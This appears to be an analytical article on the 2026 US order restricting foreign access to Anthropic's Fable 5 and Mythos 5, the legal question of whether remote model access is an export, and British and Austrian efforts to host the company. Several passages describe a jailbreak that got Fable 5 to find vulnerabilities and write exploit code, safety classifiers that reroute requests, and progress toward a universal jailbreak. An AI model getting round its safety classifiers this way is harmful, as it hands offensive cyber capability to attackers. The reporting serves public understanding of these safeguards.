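# Hosting US frontier AI labs in Europe after the 2026 access restrictions

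## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two newest AI models from the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off the same day for all customers worldwide, including Americans, and most did not regain access until 1 July. Austria later asked the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic in Europe. Whether moving to Europe would have kept the models running depends on how far US law applies to a company abroad and on what Anthropic would need there.

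Anthropic is a frontier lab, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. Training is the computation that produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to answer users' requests is called inference, and it can happen in a different building or country from the training.

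Anthropic does not give customers its models' weights. Customers send requests over the internet, the model runs on the provider's machines, and only the answer comes back. A company in Vienna that relies on Claude would therefore lose access as soon as the provider closed the connection. US export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign persons. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June (the "June order") applied such a licence requirement to the two models.

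### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. In July 2025 Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract, and the administration accepted the company's limits on how the military could use Claude. Six months later a Pentagon strategy memorandum required officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March 2026 the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk to national security. As the Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen pointed out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, the statute behind the notice deals with foreign threats to defence systems, and officials had previously used it against vendors such as China's Huawei.

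Rosen also saw a problem for allies that few people were discussing at the time. NATO members had built Anthropic's models into shared military platforms, and the British defence ministry got them through the contractor Palantir. If Washington ordered the models removed, it was unclear who would pay to replace them and how long the allies would have to do it.

The courts have so far sided with the company. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the designation and a presidential directive telling all federal agencies to stop using Claude (Fortune, 2026). On 27 August she ruled the designation unlawful, writing that "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a second designation, under another statute, in a Washington appeals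 court. Lin's ruling does not affect the June order, but the dispute raises the question of how much of the government's decision in June was about the models and how much was about the company.

### Two versions of one model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Attackers could also use the model to find vulnerabilities, so Anthropic limited access to selected cyber-defence and infrastructure organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

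European institutions were not in the first group. The Next Web (2026) reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament pressed the Commission to get the model for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to CPO Magazine, Anthropic agreed at the end of that month, and on 2 June it confirmed that it was expanding Glasswing to 150 more organisations in about 15 countries, including ENISA.

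The offer came about two months after US organisations started working with the model. ENISA and Anthropic then spent the summer negotiating what the access would cover, and the agency did not begin testing until September.

On 9 June Anthropic launched its next generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor its conversations, and when they detect a request about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, an older, weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8) answers instead. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had the cybersecurity safeguards removed and went only to Glasswing partners.

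The arrangement relies heavily on the classifiers, because anyone who could bypass all of them would effectively have Mythos 5 at Fable's price.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence to export the two models or release them to any foreign national, wherever that person lived, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Lutnick relied on a 2018 export-control statute, and lawyers immediately disputed whether it covers services used over the internet.

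Read literally, the order let Americans keep their access, but Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a French engineer in Seattle, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. An online service can usually tell roughly where a customer is and how they pay, but it does not normally know their nationality, and a single business account may serve staff of a dozen nationalities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic had minutes to act and faced criminal penalties for a mistake, so the safe way to obey was a complete shutdown.

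Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models "for all our customers", and Bloomberg reported the same in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Some press reports were wrong about who lost access. For example, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that the order forced the company to cut off all non-US users. The difference matters for the European argument because an outage that affects US and European customers alike is weaker evidence of hostility than one that affects only Europeans.

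Anthropic's other models stayed available, and some users also kept access to the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not name. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the industrial-security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco still had it a week later. Constantin counted ENISA among the bodies that the order cut off, but the agency was still negotiating and had not begun testing, so it probably lost the prospect of access rather than access it already had.

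### What the government feared, and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one and used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

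Administration officials complained about Anthropic's attitude as much as about the flaw. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quoted a senior official who blamed the order on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, relayed a Politico account that officials had first asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. There were also unconfirmed, anonymous reports that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

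Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. When it reran the cases from the Amazon report on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. The company argued that recalling Fable 5 protected nobody because the capability was already available in other models, and that applying the same standard to every developer would halt all new frontier releases.

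Anthropic ran these tests itself and stood to benefit from the result, but other evidence points the same way. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company within two days. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. Some of the officials involved later considered the document that caused the alarm misleading, according to New York Times reporting summarised by the Grenoble law professor Théodore Christakis (2026) in *The Anthropic episode*.

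Still, the government had reason to worry. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. It conceded that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it disclosed in its launch announcement that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak (a single technique that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour) in a short first round of testing. A government that believed those statements could reasonably want a say before release. The 90 minutes' notice is much harder to defend, as is the letter, which by Anthropic's account gave no details of the danger.

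### How access came back

The company's technical staff then met officials almost daily. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique and reports that it does so in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming work.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, lifting the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for Anthropic's foreign staff and for organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list named more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for everyone. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

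Four days later, on 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company fails to meet its commitments.

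Anthropic's public commitments went further than that list. It promised US agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help test them, and a "significant" allotment of computing power for government research. Some of this continued work begun almost two years earlier. The commitments also fitted an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. That scheme is voluntary, but after the events of June, a lab deciding whether to take part has to consider what might happen if it declines.

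Unlike Fable 5, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US organisations after 30 June. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on when to readmit its international partners.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government also sought to restrict OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, but by request rather than by order. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

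OpenAI complied. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies and told the government who they were. It promised general availability "in the coming weeks". In a post that Cybersecurity Dive quoted, the company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default because the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including "global partners".

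The GPT-5.6 case may be more instructive for European customers than Anthropic's. Anthropic received a legal order based on a statute, which lawyers could scrutinize, while OpenAI received only a request. When a lab agrees to hold back a model, foreign users waiting for it have no order to challenge and may not know that anyone made a request.

### Reactions in Europe

The European Commission responded on Sunday 14 June. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that powerful new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, that the challenge was shared, and that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission was studying the practical effect on European users. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, was a little sharper the next day. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026) quotes her as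 saying that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". She also said the episode underlined the need for technological sovereignty. Sovereignty here means a state's ability to keep using and governing a technology when another state objects.

National politicians were blunter, above all in France, where a presidential election was less than a year away. The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate of the right, used much the same image. Jordan Bardella, of the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral, while Jean-Luc Mélenchon, of the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." The member of parliament Philippe Latombe called the order a "kill switch" and proof that Washington would turn off a digital service Europeans depend on.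 Fortune (2026) also found calls elsewhere on the continent for Europe to build up its own models.

Christakis disagreed with the kill-switch reading, which held that Washington had aimed the order at Europe. He argued that, if the reporting is accurate, officials wanted the models offline for everybody, and their first request covered American users too. On that account, they turned to export control because it was the strongest tool immediately available, and it happens to sort people by nationality. He still thought nationality was a strange filter for dangerous use, since the order covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal. He also accepted that Europe's dependence is real, since one government had taken a capability away from the whole world in an evening.

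He seems to be right about the shutdown, but less so about the restoration. From 26 June the US government chose who could use Mythos 5, and it chose American organisations. Washington caused only part of Europe's wait. Anthropic had put US partners first in April, before any order existed, and its talks with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were slow for separate reasons. But for at least two months after the controls ended, American defenders had a tool that ENISA did not, which counts as a dependence even if no one intended it.

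### Foreign access in December 2026

The government does not appear to have issued another order like the one in June. Anthropic has *Claude Fable 5.2* on general sale to individual subscribers and businesses, and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. This is reasonable evidence that foreign customers can buy the company's best public model, but weaker evidence that the government has stopped intervening, since it could make a quiet request like the one to OpenAI without the public learning of it.

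Access to the restricted models is patchier. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, but ENISA did not get it. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get it either, although it had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos. The Commission and ENISA are now drawing up a plan for regular access to such models, with a secure testing platform expected to be ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

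## How US export law was applied to a model used over the internet

No court has decided whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the June order. That power is in doubt because the department treated answering a foreigner's question over the internet as an export of the model. Congress and the department wrote US export law for goods, software and technical information that pass from one holder to another, but Fable 5's customers never held the model.

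### The statute, the regulations and the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises the president to regulate exports of sensitive items, mainly through the Commerce Department. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, describes how this works. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the department keeps a list of controlled items (the Commerce Control List), issues licences and investigates breaches. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system day to day. The regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which here means technical information. They also apply after an item has left the United States, both to reexports from one foreign country to another and to in-country transfers, which pass the item to a new user or use within the same foreign country.

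A company can normally look up its product on the list and see which destinations need a licence. BIS can bypass the list with an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement binds the company immediately. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that these letters let the bureau avoid the delay of proposing a rule and taking public comments, and that it had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China. A chip sale to China is plainly an export, so those letters, unlike the one to Anthropic, did not raise the question of whether the transaction was an export.

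The decision received little outside scrutiny. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Congress's procedure for reviewing new agency rules probably did not apply either, since, as GAO explains, it exempts rules addressed to a single identified entity.

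The regulations also determined who counted as foreign. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and entities incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore applied to a French engineer in Seattle on a temporary work visa, but not to a French colleague with a green card.

### The two provisions Commerce cited

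One of the two, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, is part of ECRA and authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A new AI model with strong hacking abilities could reasonably count as one. But the same section provides for an interagency process to identify such technologies, and it is unclear from Kessler's testimony whether anyone had used that process to identify Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before Lutnick signed the letter.

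The other is section 744.22 of the regulations, on military intelligence. It lets BIS require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that concern about this risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But the firm calls it unprecedented to use the provision for a worldwide requirement that covers every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Harvard Law Review adds that the Commerce Department did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

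The department could answer that a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would be easy to evade, because people can open online accounts under a false name or through a third country. That is a fair point, but it is a better argument for identity checks than for denying access to an Austrian ministry.

Even if both provisions apply, they let Commerce require a licence only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and neither makes access to a model one of these.

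### Whether answering a prompt is an export

An engineer in Vienna and a French engineer in Seattle on a work visa might type the same question into Fable 5.

In the case of the engineer in Vienna, Commerce has to show that a controlled item left the United States. Only the text of an answer left, while the model's weights, source code and design stayed in the country. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the Berkeley political scientist Andrew Reddie (2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

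Nothing crossed a border in the case of the engineer in Seattle, so Commerce needs the deemed-export rule. The rule treats releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a company may make a deemed export by showing a visiting foreign engineer the drawings for a controlled machine.

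BIS explained in a 2016 rulemaking that a "release" under the rule has to reveal the underlying technology to the foreign person. "Merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical or potential access. A Fable customer sees a text box and an answer, and learns nothing directly about the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call the exchange a release of the model. If it is not a release, Commerce had no authority over foreign nationals using the model inside the United States.

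The treatment of ordinary software supports the same conclusion. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run and people mostly cannot read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. A software company can therefore give a foreign employee in Seattle a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, even though the employee could try to reconstruct the source code from it. A Fable customer, who uses the model over the internet, receives much less than a working copy.

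BIS has also addressed online services directly, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically held that a company exports nothing when it runs software on a US server and lets foreigners use it remotely, provided that they cannot download the software and do not otherwise receive code, a licence key or controlled technology.

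Fable 5 closely fits that description. Mayer Brown reports that companies across the industry have relied on the three opinions, and that BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. BIS can change its reading of its own rules, but a judge would probably ask why it did so in a private letter to one company while leaving the contrary advice on its website for everyone else.

The new reading would also be hard to limit to Anthropic. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to businesses, warned that customers might have their own compliance duties. Many companies build a model into internal tools or automated agents that send it requests without a person deciding to send each one. If access is an export, a Texas company whose coding tool passes a foreign contractor's work to a controlled model could be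 an exporter too. Mayer Brown sees the same risk for any firm selling AI products through the cloud, particularly security tools that look for software flaws.

### The government's best case

Commerce has not publicly explained its legal reasoning beyond the letters, so outside lawyers have reconstructed part of the case for the order. They have found two arguments for it.

One is distillation, a way of copying a model's abilities without access to its weights. Someone sends the model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. The new model is not identical to the original, but it can acquire much of what made the original valuable. The argument is that if this is possible, letting a foreigner query a model amounts to releasing it. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' capabilities in this way, which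 helps the government's case.

Harvard Law Review replies that the possibility of distillation is still only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations do not treat object code as a release of the source. It is hard to see why the possibility of an equally laborious extraction from a model's answers should be treated as a release. The distillation argument also would not justify the full scope of the order that Commerce issued, because distillation takes queries in bulk and the order covered even a foreign national who asked a single question.

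It is unclear whether distillation was the government's motive. The fear that an adversary might distill Mythos comes from the unconfirmed report about a China-linked group. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes that report as single-sourced. Anthropic says that officials never raised the issue.

Rozenshtein suggested the other argument, that the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. ECRA defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Some software and equipment for cyberattacks is controlled, so an answer that explains how to build or operate it might be controlled too. This argument avoids the problem of "release", because the customer receives the answer. It also fits the old advisory opinions, which protect a hosted service only if the foreign user does not receive controlled technology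 through it.

This is the better of the two arguments, and it may well be right for some individual answers. Export law could clearly apply if an engineer at a US defence supplier emailed the same text to a customer abroad, and it should not matter much that a model wrote it. But the argument is hard to extend from some answers to all of them. The letter named two models and did not mention particular outputs. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce did not identify the controlled items for which the models were supposed to be necessary. Answers that nobody has requested yet are, again, only potential access.

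Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign use only as prevention, by showing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers and that only a complete block was safe. The dispute over the Amazon jailbreak therefore matters legally as well as technically. If the filters caught nearly everything, very little controlled information was leaving the country, and a ban that also blocked harmless requests, such as those for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, was far too broad. The government's position was considerably stronger if anyone could get round the filters.

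The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", which has attracted some attention but probably proves nothing. Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to AI models of this kind.

### Why the weights are a different matter

The government would have a much stronger case if Anthropic sent the weights abroad, because the recipient would then hold the model itself. BIS has long treated the transfer of software out of the United States as an export, whether in source code or object code, and it treats making software available for download abroad the same way. Copying the weights to a machine in another country would therefore be an export whether a judge considered them technology or software.

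The classification of weights could matter more inside the United States. If weights are technology, giving them to a foreign employee is a deemed export. If they are closer to object code, which, like weights, machines can run but people cannot read, the exclusion for object code might apply. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself". Both are probably right, but no court has settled the question.

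A control limited to weights would have been much narrower than the June order. It would not have affected ordinary customers, only Anthropic staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein observes that these staff included some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

The regulations also contain an exception for software that its owner has distributed widely. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly rely on it, but it seems a poor fit, since people can use a service widely without receiving the software behind it. The exception suits open-weight models better, because their developers post the weights for anyone to download. Reddie says such models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain a file once it is published. US export law therefore applies most firmly to weights that a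 company keeps secret and later moves, which matters for any plan to run Anthropic's models on European servers.

### Other powers Washington could use

Commerce could have put models of a certain capability on the published control list. Mayer Brown suggests entry 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS has not yet classified permanently. Every developer would learn from a published entry which technical thresholds worry the government, and the entry would apply to Anthropic's competitors on the same terms. Harvard Law Review discusses a list entry as a possible way around the export problem. That is doubtful, because the list only establishes which items are controlled. What one may do with them depends on the definition of an export, and a listed model that stays on a server in Virginia has not left the country.

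For a while the list did have an entry for weights, numbered 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. It came from the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the rule also extended US jurisdiction to certain weights produced outside the country, and cautioned American cloud companies about training an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then handing over the weights. The rule did not address whether using a model remotely was an export.

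The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO found a month before the order that the rule was still legally in effect, because Commerce had announced a rescission without completing one, though much of the commentary in June 2026 treated it as already rescinded. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, his department already had a control on model weights that it was declining to enforce. Reviving it would have been embarrassing and would not have restricted customers who use a model over the internet.

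Sanctions law reaches further than export law in some respects. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and the Treasury's sanctions office administers most of the resulting programmes. Its Russia sanctions already cover certain "cloud-based services", so the government would not have to treat a service as a shipment in order to restrict it.

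The drawback is the Berman Amendment, an exemption that bars the president from using these powers against "informational materials". Congress meant to protect the free exchange of information, and a model's written answers arguably qualify. The government would probably reply that the Treasury's version of the exemption protects only materials that already exist, whereas a model composes its answers on request. That reply would be awkward because it would weaken the government's position under export law, where answers that do not yet exist are merely potential.

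Executive Order 13873 already declares an emergency over foreign threats to American information technology, but Harvard Law Review considers it a bad match because it targets imports and requires agencies to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter that made the June order so quick.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The most direct solution would be for Congress to give Commerce the power explicitly, which the House of Representatives voted to do on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* adds "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines the term as a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from somewhere other than where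 the item is. The commerce secretary must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would have to inform congressional committees of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

Under that text, an order like the one in June would have had a much stronger legal basis. The definition covers any foreign person, whether in Vienna or Beijing, and any item subject to US jurisdiction under the Act, whether or not it is on the control list. There could still be a dispute over whether the running model is such an item, but no longer over whether remote use is covered.

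The Senate's version has the same title but is narrower. Its sponsors, the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden, were mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. Their bill covers only people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and only items on the control list, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). It would not have supported the June order, because Fable 5 was not on the list and most of the foreigners who lost access came from other places. The difference between the two versions therefore matters to European customers.

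Lawyers have also used the bill as evidence against the order. When McCormick introduced it, he said BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced chips remotely. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein infer that Congress would not have considered a bill if the power already existed. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

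The House passed its bill by 369 votes to 22 and sent it to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill does not appear to have advanced since. Unless the Senate acts before the new Congress begins in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases. Legion sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It was building Fable 5 into its product and employed developers who worked from Canada. The Next Web reported that Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against its enforcement.

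Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and the emergency-powers statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that no existing control classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and it invoked the exemption for informational materials.

The order had not required Anthropic to cut off Americans, so the government might have blamed Anthropic for part of Legion's loss. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's response in the complaint, that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had only obeyed under threat of enforcement.

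The judge never had to decide any of this, because Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the filing and Legion then dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal and links it to the return of international access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said companies still needed clear guidelines on the broader questions about government authority that the case had raised.

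A court ruling may be difficult to get. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, and the government can withdraw it before a court has heard the arguments. The developer is best placed to sue, but it also has the strongest reasons to negotiate, because it wants its product back on sale and will need the government's goodwill for the next one.

### Commerce's position since June

The department lifted the controls but kept its position that access to the model could count as an export. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which Reddie quotes, still treated access by the approved organisations as a matter of exports, "including deemed exports and reexports". His letter of 30 June used much the same terms and said only that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News (2026). That wording implies that the earlier requirement had been valid and that the department had chosen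 to end it.

BIS issued a major rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns hardware. BIS (2026) announced it under the heading "American Super Intelligence Technology", meaning advanced chips and servers. The rule requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer such chips when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule does not target European companies that rent the same chips.

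BIS attached the licence requirement to the movement of the chip and made it depend on who would use the chip afterwards, rather than declaring that renting out a chip over the internet is an export. This let the bureau do much of what McCormick had said it lacked the power to do, without a new statute and without openly abandoning the old opinions. Wiley judges that the rule "materially narrows" the earlier exemption for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. The rule's design matters for the argument about Fable because the same technique could work for weights that a company wants to send abroad, but would not work for a model that stays on servers in the United States, where there is no movement for BIS to license.

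The November rule also finally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the deletions, effective on 19 November, include entry 4E091 for model weights. Weights can still be controlled, because section 744.22 allows an "is informed" letter for any item subject to the regulations, whether or not it has its own entry on the list. But the deletion removed the only published standard developers could use to determine in advance which weights needed a licence.

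As of early December 2026, BIS does not appear to have published any rule on access to AI models. To stop foreigners from using a model now, it would have to send another private letter and rely on the same disputed reading of "export". A developer that received such a letter could have good legal arguments and still switch the model off the same evening, as Anthropic did, because a court would take weeks to rule.

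## What Britain and Austria offered Anthropic

Britain and Austria both tried to attract Anthropic in 2026, for different reasons. British officials drew up their proposals in the spring, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon and before any foreign customer had lost access to a model. They wanted jobs, investment and a share listing. An Austrian state secretary wrote to the European Commission at the end of June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. He wanted to secure Europe's access to the technology, but he did not say how hosting the company in Europe would do that.

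### The British proposals

Around the time of the Pentagon dispute, the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising "a stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. The newspaper describes the letter as an invitation to move to London, while other reports say it encouraged the company to expand there. Khan could offer little beyond goodwill, because the mayor does not control corporation tax, copyright law or the rules for listing shares.

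The national government could offer more. Staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sketched options ranging from a larger London office to a dual listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade on stock exchanges in both the United States and London. They planned to present these to Amodei when he visited in late May, and the prime minister's office supported the work. One person familiar with the plans called the dual listing "the dream". The same sources thought it unlikely, according to a summary in Particle.news' *UK Courts Anthropic With London Expansion Push and Possible Dual Listing*.

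All of this comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Financial Times. City AM reported that business secretary Peter Kyle said on the record only that he hoped several fast-growing firms, including Anthropic, would invest more in Britain.

The British government had clear motives for courting Anthropic. Officials had realised that Britain had no home-grown competitor to the leading American labs. In March they announced a state-backed AI research lab with £40 million in funding, at a time when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The London Stock Exchange had also failed to attract a big AI company.

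Neither proposal would have protected British users from an order like the one in June. A second listing changes where investors can buy the shares, but it does not move the company's legal home, its weights or its computers. A bigger office would have brought more researchers to London, but the June order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so British staff and customers alike would have lost access to the two models. British officials were responding to a different problem, so their approach is not a precedent for what Austria later had in mind.

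### What came of them

Anthropic did expand quickly in London. On 16 April it announced that it had chosen a building near Euston for about 800 people, four times its London staff at the time. According to CoStar News' *British Land and RLAM sign AI pioneer Anthropic* (2026), the lease covers 158,000 square feet, substantially more than 800 people need. Anthropic was therefore probably planning to grow further.

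The government's proposals probably did not cause the London expansion. Companies usually take months to negotiate a lease of that size, and Amodei had not yet made the visit at which officials planned to present their ideas. Anthropic said it chose Britain for its ambitious businesses, institutions that understand AI safety and large pool of talent. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) quoted Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House, who thought the dispute might have sped up the move and raised the question of "political signalling" to the Trump administration. But Wilkinson also pointed to Britain's lower corporation tax and the cluster of AI companies around King's Cross, and thought the expansion would probably have happened within a few years anyway.

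OpenAI's expansion in London supports the ordinary business explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London* noted that OpenAI had committed in February to expanding there. In the same week as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI signalled that it would more than double its British workforce.

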